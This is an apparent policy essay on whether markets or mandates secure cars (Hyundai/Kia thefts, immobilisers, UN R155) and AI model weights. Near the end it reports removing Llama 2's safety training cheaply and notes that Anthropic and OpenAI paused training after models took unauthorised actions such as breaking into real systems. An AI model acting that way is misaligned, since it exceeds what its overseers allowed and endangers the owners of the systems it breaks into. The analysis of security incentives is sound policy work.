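Owners of older cars had to wait until February 2023 for the companies to begin offering free anti-theft software, roughly two years after thefts rose sharply in Wisconsin. Hyundai had planned to start selling these owners a security kit in October 2022, and from November the companies supplied police departments with steering-wheel locks to give away. Around the start of 2023, the insurers State Farm and Progressive stopped writing new policies for some of the cars in some areas. By the time the software came out, the companies faced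 pressure from insurers, angry owners, lawsuits and bad publicity, so we can't tell which mattered most.

The software was available for about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias. It makes the alarm last a minute instead of 30 seconds and prevents the car from starting without a key in the ignition. Unlike a passive immobiliser, it works only if the driver locks the car with the remote control, and many people use the switch on the door instead. About a fifth of the affected cars could not take the software, some because they lacked the alarm it relies on. The companies offered the owners of cars that could not take it a metal sleeve to protect the ignition lock.

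The software campaign was not a recall. Attorneys general from 17 states had urged NHTSA to order one in 2023, but NHTSA replied that it had found neither a safety defect nor a breach of its standards. American regulators therefore could not use a recall, their strongest legal tool in the Jeep case, even though the thefts had led to deaths and no deaths from the Jeep flaw have been confirmed.

### Did the software work?

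The companies gave the institute the identification number of every eligible car and the date of any upgrade. Its analysts matched these with insurance records and compared claims for cars with and without the upgrade. A car counted as not upgraded until the month its owner had the software installed. The analysts adjusted for the car's model and age, the state, local vehicle density, the calendar month, the insurance deductible, and the driver's age, sex and marital status.

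The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024) gave the results for 2023, and a 2025 bulletin with the same title added another year of data.

| Upgraded cars compared with others | Claims in 2023 | Claims in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Thefts of the whole car | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims | 61% higher | 50% higher |
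| Share of eligible Hyundais with the upgrade at the end of the period | 30% | 41% |
| Share of eligible Kias with the upgrade at the end of the period | 28% | 40% |

"All theft claims" includes claims for stolen parts and belongings, which the software doesn't protect. This is probably why thefts of whole cars fell by more.

The weakness of this design is that owners chose whether to get the upgrade. People who make time to visit a dealer may also be more careful to park in a garage and lock their doors, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Owners in neighbourhoods with many thefts had more reason to go, which would make the software look less effective than it is, because the analysts could adjust for the state but not the neighbourhood.

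Upgraded cars had many more broken windows than cars without the upgrade. They should have had fewer if they simply belonged to more careful people in quieter places. The institute's explanation is that thieves broke in, failed to start the car and left it damaged, which fits a device that does stop thefts. It also means that owners who upgraded still paid for the weakness, although a broken window is much cheaper than a stolen car.

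The software's effect on upgraded cars can explain only part of the later fall in thefts. If 41 percent of cars have an upgrade that cuts theft claims by 46 percent, average claims should fall by about 19 percent. Claims for the eligible cars actually fell by about 70 percent between mid-2023 and December 2024, and claims for cars without the software fell too. The theft fad may have faded, or thieves may have avoided these models once they could no longer count on an easy theft. If thieves did avoid them, the upgraded cars also protected the others, and comparing the two groups would miss that benefit. Even after the fall, the eligible cars had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicles a year, compared with a national average below three.

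The companies told IIHS that they had upgraded about 60 percent of eligible cars by mid-July 2024, but the institute's own data still showed around 40 percent at the end of that year. The institute's database does not cover every insurer, and its list of eligible cars includes some that owners have since scrapped. By either figure, millions of cars remained unprotected well over a year after the software came out. The Jeep recall, by comparison, had reached 80 percent in about a year.

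### Who paid for the thefts?

Owners, insurers, cities and states tried to recover money from the companies. The table shows how their main claims stood in early December 2026.

| Who made the claim | What they seek or obtained | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Up to $145 million in payments, plus free software | Appeals court upheld the settlement in January 2026 |
| 35 attorneys general | Free metal sleeves for all affected cars, $4.5 million for owners and $4.5 million for the states | Settled in December 2025 |
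| Insurers | More than $1 billion | Undecided |
| Cities in Ohio and Wisconsin | Damages for negligence | Court allowed the claims to proceed in June 2025 |

The owners' settlement covers more than 9 million vehicles, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported an estimated total value of $200 million. Quinn Emanuel, the companies' law firm, puts it at more than $275 million in *Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in "Kia Boyz" Class Action* (2026), and notes that the companies did not admit liability. Two objectors argued that the payout was too small or neglected owners whose cars had not been stolen, but the court disagreed, according to Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*.

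The settlement with the states could cost more, because the companies estimate that fitting the sleeves to every eligible car could cost over $500 million. It also requires them to fit immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States. The states have in effect imposed a mandate on the two companies that had been slowest to act, years after thefts of their cars became a national problem and after both had already started fitting immobilisers in new cars.

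Hyundai and Kia argued that the insurers suing them should not recover anything, because the insurers had collected premiums to cover theft. In November 2023 the judge, James Selna, refused to dismiss the case and wrote that on the insurers' account, "the level of fault is almost entirely on the defendants". The insurers had priced their policies partly on past losses, which had looked normal.

In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived the insurers' claims against the two Korean parent companies. A lower court had dismissed those claims because it found that it had no authority over the parents. The appeals court noted that the parents had shipped most of their American-bound cars through California, but it left part of the question of authority to the lower court. It also did not decide whether anyone owes the insurers money (Santiago).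 The case against the American subsidiaries had never depended on this ruling. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) can therefore make the insurers sound closer to payment than they are.

Cities have a harder case to make than owners or insurers, because they neither bought nor insured the cars. Their claims are for policing and other public costs. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims* (2025) reports that a divided appeals court nonetheless held that the companies owed the cities a duty of ordinary care. If the cities eventually win, carmakers will have to take into account more of the losses that thefts impose on others.

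Leaving out the immobilisers lost the companies money if fitting them would have cost much less per car than the companies later had to pay out. By a rough calculation, the payments to owners, the sleeves and the sums for the states come to about $654 million, or about $73 for each of 9 million cars. If the insurers also recovered $1 billion, the total would rise to about $184 a car. These figures leave out legal fees and damage to the brands, but they assume that every owner comes in for a sleeve, which is very unlikely. The insurers' case counts 14.3 million cars, and using that number would reduce both figures by more than a third.

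Leaving out the device may not have looked like a bad bet at the time. The oldest affected cars are 2011 models, and the owners' settlement became final in the trial court only in October 2024. A manager cutting costs in 2011 would have seen a certain saving that year against an uncertain bill more than a decade later, when someone else would probably have the job. This is a problem for the backed version of the market claim, because the threat of liability did not make the companies fit the device in time, even though the courts may make them pay a good part of the losses.

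### What did Europe's mandate achieve?

Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard studied Europe's rule in *The Engine Immobiliser: A Non-starter for Car Thieves* (2016), using Dutch data on thefts of individual car models from 1995 to 2008. Because the rule applied to new cars, they could compare cars built before and after it took effect and follow both groups as they aged. This helps separate the immobiliser's effect from general changes in crime, which would have affected old and new cars alike.

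Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that immobilisers cut the overall rate of car theft by about 40 percent in the published article, and by about 50 percent in an earlier version. Both figures account for the extra thefts of older cars by thieves who could no longer start newer ones. They put the cost at about €1,500 for each theft prevented, well below what a stolen car costs society.

Suppose that thieves steal 50 new cars and 50 old ones a year. Immobilisers then cut thefts of new cars to 10, but thieves take 10 more old ones instead. Thefts of new cars have fallen by 40, but total thefts have fallen by only 30. A study that looked only at protected cars would exaggerate the benefit because it would not subtract the 10 extra thefts of old cars. Owners of old cars are also worse off because other people bought immobilisers. The problem fades as old cars leave the road, and it fades faster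 if a mandate puts immobilisers in every new car.

The study is good evidence that immobilisers work, but weaker evidence that Europe needed a law. Some European makers fitted them before 1998 and would probably have kept doing so without a law. Other improvements to cars built around the same time, such as stronger door locks, could also explain part of the effect. In the United States, which had no such law, vehicle thefts fell by more than half between 1991 and 2014, although most other crime fell as well. The law's clearest effect was probably to make companies like Hyundai and Kia fit immobilisers in their cheapest cars.

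### Can a market supply protection that mostly helps other people?

An immobiliser protects the car it is in. LoJack is a hidden tracker that lets police follow a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so most of its deterrent effect benefits other owners in the area.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured this effect in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They followed large American cities from 1981 to 1994, as LoJack became available in some of them at different times. Cities with rising theft might have been keener to get LoJack, which would distort a simple comparison. To address this, they relied on the company's need for official approval in each state, which could take years for reasons unrelated to theft.

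When the share of cars with LoJack rose by one percentage point, car thefts in large cities fell by about 20 percent. Other crimes hardly changed, so generally better policing is an unlikely explanation. Such a small increase can have such a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If one car in a hundred has a tracker, a thief who takes a hundred cars has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one that police can follow, perhaps to a workshop full of other stolen cars.

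Ayres and Levitt estimated that the buyer of a LoJack tracker received less than a tenth of its total benefit. They also estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefits of one more tracker were about 15 times its cost to society. If a tracker costs $600 and produces $9,000 of benefits, but the buyer gets less than $900 of them, many people will reasonably decide not to buy one. An insurer could subsidise trackers, but it would share the savings with every other insurer in the city. Both estimates come from a period when few cars had trackers and theft was common, so an extra tracker would probably be worth less today.

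A private company invented LoJack, a very effective anti-theft system, and sold it at a profit. The market therefore did not fail completely, but it supplied too few of these systems.

### Did insurers fix keyless theft?

Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is merely nearby. Thieves with radio equipment can relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house, so the immobiliser receives the correct code and lets the engine start. Aurélien Francillon, Boris Danev and Srdjan Capkun showed in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011) that this worked on all ten models they tested, from eight makers. Makers kept selling vulnerable cars for years. Europe's mandate did not prevent this, because the cars had immobilisers.

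British insurers put more pressure on the industry. In 2019 Thatcham Research, which insurers fund, began publishing security ratings that took keyless theft into account, and rated six of the first 11 cars "poor". Thieves came to favour Range Rovers, and by 2023 some owners in London were struggling to find insurance they could afford. Jaguar Land Rover started offering its own policies. It also said it would spend more than £10 million extending security upgrades to older cars, although no law required it to upgrade cars it had already sold.

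Jaguar Land Rover stood to lose more from theft than Hyundai and Kia did. People are unlikely to buy an expensive car they cannot insure, and many of its customers lease, so when older Range Rovers lose resale value, the monthly payments on new ones rise. By the time Hyundai and Kia offered their software, their new cars already had immobilisers, and most of the owners who needed the software had bought a cheap car years earlier.

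## Did making vehicle cybersecurity compulsory improve it?

Europe's immobiliser rule required one device, and researchers could later count stolen cars to see whether it worked. UN R155, the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, is harder to judge because it does not prescribe a device and the most dangerous attacks it is meant to prevent were already rare. It clearly changed which cars companies could sell in Europe and what they had to show an inspector before selling them, but it is much less certain whether it made cars harder to hack.

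### What does UN R155 require?

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), requires a carmaker to pass a check of the company and then of each model. The company check assesses the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, meaning the people, responsibilities and procedures it uses to deal with attacks. The system must cover each model from design until the last car of that type leaves the road. The company must show how it identifies and ranks risks, tests its defences and handles risks from suppliers. It must also watch for attacks and new flaws in cars it has already sold, and deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with any that need a response.

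Each country that applies the regulation appoints an approval authority. The authority, or a technical organisation working for it, examines the company's system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

A company with a certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle model. It must identify the model's critical parts, assess the risks to them and add "proportionate" protections. It must also consider every threat in a long annex, including dishonest employees, forged messages, corrupted updates and infected USB sticks. The authority reads the documents, then tests a vehicle to check that the protections are there. It tests only a sample of the protections, concentrating on the highest risks, and may do so together with the maker.

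Suppose a new car comes with an app that unlocks its doors. The maker would have to consider that a thief could break into the server behind the app or send the car a forged command. It might decide that the car should accept only commands with a valid digital signature. The authority could check the design documents and then send the test car an unsigned command. If the doors opened, the car would lack the protection the maker had described.

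After approval, the company must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the company's certificate, and the company may also lose its model approvals as a result.

The regulation took effect in January 2021 and became compulsory in stages. It applied to new vehicle types from July 2022, according to S&P Global Mobility, which analyses the car industry. In the European Union it has covered all newly registered cars, vans, trucks and buses since 7 July 2024 (Medam).

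The requirements were looser for older designs first approved before 1 July 2024. If a maker could show that it had been impossible to develop a model under the new management system, it only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The maker could also use a different protection if one from the annex was technically impossible.

An approval from one country should generally let a maker sell the vehicle model in the others. This could tempt makers to look for a lenient authority, as software vendors looked for undemanding laboratories under the Common Criteria. To discourage this, each authority must tell the others its methods and minimum standards before it grants its first approval, and the others can object.

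### What do ISO/SAE 21434 and China's standard add?

R155 contains little detail about how engineers should do the work. Most of that detail comes from ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard. An engineer who follows it might start with something worth protecting, such as the commands to the brakes, then work out how an attacker could reach it, how difficult that would be and how much harm the attack would do. The standard also covers what to do when somebody reports a flaw in a finished car.

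*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes R155's requirements as mapping closely to the ISO/SAE 21434 standard. Companies can satisfy R155 in other ways, and the regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what inspectors should know. NHTSA's voluntary guidance draws on a draft of the same standard.

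China's rule is more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44495-2024* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026 and combines a management system like R155's with technical tests. Testers scan the car for unnecessary open network ports, which would have caught the one in the Jeep, and check whether the car obeys forged remote commands. Systems that connect to the outside must have no unresolved serious flaws that were published in an official database more than six months earlier. Cars with older certificates have a transition period, according to IGARR's *China* (2025). In July 2026 the government also published draft voluntary standards on grading vehicle vulnerabilities and on the security of car chips, according to SESEC's *Three National Standards for Automotive Cybersecurity and Data Protection Proposed*. R155 has changed less. The version in force since January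 2025 covers motorcycles, and the European Union will make it compulsory for them between December 2027 and June 2029 (Medam). Britain has proposed a further supplement on developing software and operating vehicle fleets, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

### Why did Porsche withdraw the petrol Macan from Europe?

R155's most visible effect came in 2024, when Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of the Macan, a popular SUV, in the European Union but kept selling it elsewhere. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* quotes the company as saying the "platform will not be converted" to meet the EU's General Safety Regulation. That law covers more than cybersecurity, but Porsche later attributed the gap in its European supply specifically to the cybersecurity rules. BusinessLive's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024) reports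 that complying would have meant redeveloping the car's electrical architecture, which Porsche considered too expensive and slow.

Press reports said makers had withdrawn nine models because of R155. S&P Global Mobility asked its production forecasters and confirmed five of them: the Macan, Porsche's Boxster and Cayman sports cars, and Audi's R8 and TT. *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024) also mentions Volkswagen's Up and its Transporter T6.1 van, but neither is among the five. The Up was already 12 years old, so Volkswagen may have been ready to drop it anyway.

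Losing the European market for these cars hurt Porsche. It delivered about 15,400 fewer cars in Europe in 2025 than in 2024, and said the missing petrol models were one reason. It delivered 38,961 petrol Macans elsewhere in 2025.

The withdrawals are fairly good evidence that market incentives had not brought every car up to the new standard. Porsche is an expensive brand with a reputation to protect, and it sold 20,117 Macans in Europe in part of 2023. Yet in the ten years after the car went on sale in 2014, its customers evidently never gave Porsche enough reason to redesign the electronics. Buyers outside the European Union still had not given it enough reason after the withdrawal. Hyundai and Kia had likewise left immobilisers out of American cars while fitting them to the same models in Canada.

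This does not show that a Macan was easy to hack, because a model can also fail when its maker lacks the right evidence. Engineers who designed a car before 2014 were unlikely to have documented its risks in the form an inspector wanted a decade later. But paperwork was probably not the main problem, since the easier terms for older designs should have helped with this and Porsche described the obstacle as an engineering one.

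A maker may also withdraw a car it could have fixed, because the fix would cost more than the remaining sales are worth. S&P Global Mobility estimated that adapting even a small, simple model could easily cost more than $1 million. Spread over the Macans sold in Europe in that part of 2023, $1 million would be about $50 per car. Porsche would surely have paid that, so the real cost must have been much higher. *Tempting the Fate of the furious*, an academic article on R155, cites a figure of up to $50 million for developing a separate version of one model to meet another market's rules. Over a similar number of cars, $50 million would be about $2,500 each. Porsche was also about to introduce an electric Macan, so it would have had little time to recover the money.

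A supporter of the strong version of the market claim could therefore say that Europeans lost a car they liked in return for a benefit nobody has measured. The Macans already on European roads kept their old electronics, so only people who would otherwise have bought a new Macan could have benefited.

### Did cars become more secure?

No sound study has measured R155's effect on the security of cars. Basu and Staron collected figures for the years before and after R155 began to apply, but they did not compare cars approved under it with other cars. A rise in recorded flaws could also mean either less secure cars or better reporting.

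A better study would have the same experts test similar cars from before and after the mandate, in Europe and in the United States. Even that study could underestimate the mandate's effect, because carmakers often use the same electronics everywhere. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the experts find an average of 10 serious flaws in the older cars in both places, but 6 in the newer European cars and 7 in the newer American ones. European cars improved by 4 and American cars by 3, so the estimated effect of the mandate would be only 1 fewer flaw per car. But if American cars improved only because they share parts with European ones, the mandate's actual effect would be the full 4.

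Some of the improvement probably began before the mandate. S&P Global Mobility treats 2016 as roughly the year when most carmakers started to consider cybersecurity in their designs. That was soon after the Jeep recall and more than four years before R155 took effect. Publicity and the threat of recalls are more likely causes of that early change than R155, although some companies may have expected regulation.

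R155 probably helped with the lack of preparation that delayed GM's repair, because a company as unprepared as GM was in 2010 should not get a certificate today. Under the regulation, Fiat Chrysler would also have had to explain to an authority why it closed the open port in new Jeeps a year before it did anything for existing owners. The authority would have decided whether eighteen months was a "reasonable timeframe".

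But a company's procedure may not work in every part of the company. In June 2024, almost two years after R155 began to apply to new vehicle types, Curry still had to ask Kia where to report a flaw that let strangers unlock its cars. Kia sells in Europe, so it presumably had a certified management system by then, and R155's annex lists break-ins through a company's servers. Perhaps the certified procedures did not cover the American dealer site, in which case Kia could have had a valid European certificate while its American customers were exposed.

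Tesla also needs approval to sell in Europe, and its cars have flaws too. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) describes how a fake mobile phone mast could get a Tesla to connect and reveal its SIM card's identity number, which could help someone track the car. The researchers considered this a violation of R155's principles on secure communication. An approval authority might disagree, since the regulation asks for proportionate protection and the cars' essential driving functions may not depend on the mobile connection. Either way, a certificate does not guarantee that a car has no flaws, and it would be unreasonable to expect any rule to guarantee that.

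R155 has almost certainly made companies spend more on security, although there is no reliable figure for how much. S&P Global Mobility expects some of them to need more in-house experts and their own centres for monitoring attacks. But as with the banks and their cash machines, spending more does not necessarily mean better protection.

The yearly reports that companies send to the approval authorities might answer some of these questions, but R155 does not require anyone to publish those reports. Buyers can see an approval mark on the car, but it shows only that the vehicle model passed. A carmaker that does much more than the minimum gets the same mark, so the mandate does little to help customers and insurers reward the extra work.

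### What does R155 leave out?

Approval under R155 covers whole vehicles, but not many of the devices that owners connect to them, such as the tracker that could cut off a car's fuel. Chargers and phone apps can also give an attacker a way in. Many of these products come under another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required their makers to report flaws that attackers are actively using. Medam classified 75 such products and vehicle systems and found three outside both the Act and compulsory approval under R155, or 25 under another plausible reading of the law. Neither law requires the maker of a charger or dashcam to warn the carmaker about a flaw that could affect its cars.

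The regulation may also be weak for old cars. A company is supposed to look after a model until the last one is off the road, which could take decades. But an authority's main threat is to withdraw approval, and that matters much less to a company that has stopped making the model. The company could still lose the certificate it needs for its newer models, however. Regulators seem unsure how far their powers extend. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a request for guidance on the legal basis of duties that continue after production ends, with R155 among the examples.

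### Could a security mandate make people less safe?

Caleb Watney and Cyril Draffin (2017) opposed binding federal security standards in *Addressing New Challenges in Automotive Cybersecurity*, a paper for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. They accepted that hackers could kill people and that one flaw shared by a whole fleet could threaten the country. But about 40,000 people had died on American roads in the previous year, and an estimated 94 percent of crashes resulted from human error. They thought that automated and connected cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that rules delaying these cars could therefore cause more deaths than they prevented.

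If driverless cars would prevent a quarter of those 40,000 deaths, a one-year delay would result in 10,000 more deaths. There is still no confirmed case of a criminal remotely taking over a moving car, so a mandate that caused such a delay would have to prevent a major disaster to make up for it.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much delay a rule causes. The models known to have left the European market because of R155 were old designs. S&P Global Mobility expects cars with newer, more centralised electronics to comply without an expensive retrofit. R155 may therefore have sped up the replacement of old technology. It could still slow a small company building its first driverless car, because the company has no compliance department and would have to pay for one from the sales of a single model. A serious attack could also cause delay if it made people afraid to use driverless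 cars.

Watney and Draffin raised other objections in Brookings' *To handle driverless cars, cybersecurity regulation needs a software update*. American safety standards often take years to write or update, while attackers can change their methods in days. If every company has to install the same defences, an attacker who defeats one car may be able to defeat them all. Companies that only have to satisfy the regulator may also lose interest in industry bodies such as Auto-ISAC.

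The first objection is right that rules arrive slowly. R155 took effect more than five years after the Jeep demonstration and did not cover every new car in Europe until nine years after it. But once a rule like this is in force, it does not need an amendment for every new kind of attack, because companies have to consider relevant threats that are missing from the annex and keep their assessments current.

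The worry about uniform defences applies more to rules that prescribe technology than to R155, which mostly regulates the process and lets each company choose its own protections. *Automotive Cybersecurity* (2019) describes the aim of ISO/SAE 21434 as providing a framework for managing risk "without indicating specific technologies". This flexibility also partly answers Kirzner's concern that regulation prevents firms from discovering better methods. For encryption, however, companies must follow accepted standards or justify doing something else, which is probably sensible because home-made encryption tends to be weak. Markets can also produce uniformity. The vehicles in the Jeep recall shared a flaw because they used radios from the same supplier, which no security mandate had required Fiat Chrysler to buy.

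There is also little sign that R155 has crowded out industry cooperation. Auto-ISAC still had a large membership in 2025, even though many carmakers that sell in America also have to comply with R155 in Europe. Auto-ISAC might have grown faster without the mandate.

Leaving the method to companies makes the rule harder to enforce. An inspector can easily tell whether a car has an immobiliser, but has to use judgement to decide whether a company's risk assessment is good enough. China's tests are easier to check and harder to satisfy with paperwork. But they are more likely to go out of date, and a company may do only what they require.

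Watney and Draffin proposed a mandate too, but one under which each carmaker would set its own security standard and compete to set a higher one. They proposed that NHTSA require each carmaker to submit a detailed security plan, publish the parts that would not help an attacker, and hire independent hackers to test whether the company had kept its promises. If it had not, the agency could order a recall.

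Their plan would give the public more information than R155 does. Journalists and insurers could compare companies' promises, much as British insurers began to compare cars' resistance to keyless theft. But a company could promise very little, keep that promise, and suffer only if somebody noticed and customers cared. A country could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum standard for all companies and publishing independent test results for those that want to show they do better.

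*Tempting the Fate of the furious* raises a different objection, arguing that regulators responded to public fear shaped by films, staged demonstrations and alarming headlines. Its title comes from a 2017 action film in which hackers send driverless cars racing through crowded streets. Academics sometimes added to the fear. One article cited an attack on London in which criminals had supposedly held passengers to ransom inside their cars. There was no sign that this had happened, and the story seems to have come from an imaginary scenario in two newspapers. Rules that respond to such fears could neglect ordinary dangers in favour of spectacular ones, and become "security theatre" that makes people trust cars more without making them safer.

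This criticism is partly right, because regulators acted after researchers' demonstrations rather than after a wave of real attacks. But a staged attack can reveal a real flaw, and regulators should not have to wait for criminals to exploit it before acting. R155's list of threats is also less dramatic than the criticism implies, and includes tampering with keys and immobilisers, falsifying mileage and breaking into company servers.

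## Do AI developers have reason enough to protect their model weights?

Anyone could buy a Jeep and take it apart to test its security, but nobody outside an AI company can do that with the servers that hold its model weights. An AI developer therefore faces less scrutiny than a carmaker over how well it protects them. The developer's willingness to spend on security depends on how much it would lose from a theft, so it may spend too little if the theft would also harm others.

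### Who loses what when someone steals the weights?

After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights, but it no longer has the only one. Another company could run the stolen model and sell access for little more than the cost of the computers, so the developer would have to cut its prices or lose sales.

The size of that loss depends on the thief. An American start-up could not openly sell a stolen model for long before the developer sued, but a company protected by a foreign government might be able to. An intelligence agency that only wanted help writing hacking tools would not take any sales from the developer.

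A theft could also damage customers' trust, though perhaps less than one might expect. Unlike Jeep owners, who were in danger themselves, a law firm that uses an AI model to draft contracts suffers no direct harm if a spy copies the weights, which are separate from the documents the firm uploads. The firm might still move to a competitor because it worries that the same intruder could read those documents. But this gives customers a reason to demand protection mainly for their own data.

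When weights are stolen, the public faces a model without safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in the talk *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, described an experiment at Palisade Research, the nonprofit he directs. For a few hundred dollars, his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. A thief could do the same to a much more capable model and ask it for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the victims would struggle to prove which model had helped.

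A state may lose a strategic lead if someone steals a developer's model weights. In an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "AI models are now tools of global and national strategic consequence". He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. He has since written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A Chinese developer with enough computers could close that gap by stealing the file that holds a leading American model's weights.

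The short lead also limits the damage, because a thief who could have built an equally good model within a year gains at most a year. This is somewhat reassuring if the concern is lost sales, but less so if the thief uses the stolen model to speed up its own research or a criminal needs it for only a few weeks.

### Why might a developer protect its weights well anyway?

Even so, a developer has a lot to lose. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could face regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business if it failed to keep foreign state actors from accessing its technology. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, partly as a defence against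 lawsuits, so what a company gives up for security is more informative than its warnings.

Anthropic has given up quite a lot for security. In 2022 its security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon, although no American law required this growth.

Anthropic took a more expensive step by delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in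 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security and related work.

*Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft. This may be the same delay. The company told investors that such measures could slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

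Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If shareholders had seen the delay mainly as lost revenue, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is hard to interpret. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which may have made investors more optimistic about its models.

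Amodei also argues that one careful company can make others more careful through "market-like forces". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff is a plausible market incentive, because a few hundred researchers matter a great deal to these companies and many of them worry about AI. But these researchers may also dislike security measures that slow their work.

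### How much does Anthropic's delay prove?

The pause may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, which sounds like a long delay in a field where, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious and that somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

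Six weeks is also very short compared with what some critics want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the response, thinks making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown.

Anthropic does not exist only to make money, which is a bigger problem for the strong version of the market claim. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amodei and his colleagues can therefore pay for security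 that other shareholders would not choose. Although their decision is good evidence that a developer can withstand a delay, it only weakly supports the claim that the market would make an ordinary company accept one.

Other developers have paused too, but after something went wrong in public. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic had earlier stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI for two. They stopped because their models had taken unauthorised actions, such as breaking into real systems, not because anyone had stolen weights. Fiat Chrysler likewise moved fastest after *Wired* had shown a Jeep losing power on a highway, and a theft of weights that stayed out of public view would not create that kind of pressure.

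### Why might a developer still do too little?

*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay by Miles Brundage that appears to date from early 2025, explains why developers hold back on security. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says the direct costs of staff and equipment matter less than the time that security takes from research. If fewer employees can access the weights, some will find it harder to contribute. If teams stop telling each other what they are working on, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a nearby competitor.

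The company pays these costs immediately and with certainty, while the benefit is preventing a theft that might otherwise happen, perhaps years later. Brundage adds that the public might not learn of a successful theft, in which case users and national security would suffer while "the company pays no direct financial or reputational price".

A rough example with invented numbers shows how secret thefts could weaken a developer's financial reason to protect its weights. A security programme costs the developer $1 billion in delayed products and cuts the chance that a foreign state steals its model from 20 percent to 5 percent. A theft that became public would cost the company $10 billion, and a secret theft would cost it nothing. If every theft became public, the programme would save the company $1.5 billion on average, so it would be worth buying. If only a quarter did, it would save $375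 million on average, and the company would make more money without it, even though the programme would benefit everyone else just as much.

Even a secret theft can hurt the developer, since a competitor might use the stolen weights to win customers. But the developer might never learn why the competitor had suddenly improved, so its managers would have no reason to regret saving money on security.

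Competition makes delays more damaging. Brundage thinks a measure that slowed research by half would be untenable for a company whose rivals are only months behind. Few measures slow research that much on their own, but introducing all of them at once would seriously disrupt a company, so developers add them gradually. Ladish's rough guess was that protection against the strongest attackers would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Companies that spent that much would fall behind those that didn't.

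Cash is probably not the main obstacle for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. A month before Amodei announced the delay, Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that most steps of this kind had to apply to the whole industry. Amodei is responsible for one of the best examples of voluntary restraint, but he does not think such restraint is enough, and his November essay also asks for legislation.

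A careful developer may also gain little from its spending on security if others stay careless. A state that cannot break into the best-protected developer can steal a slightly weaker model from another. The careful developer keeps its weights but still has to compete with a stolen frontier model, and the public is hardly any safer. Security at the frontier therefore resembles Varian's weakest-link problem.

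### Can customers and insurers make up the difference?

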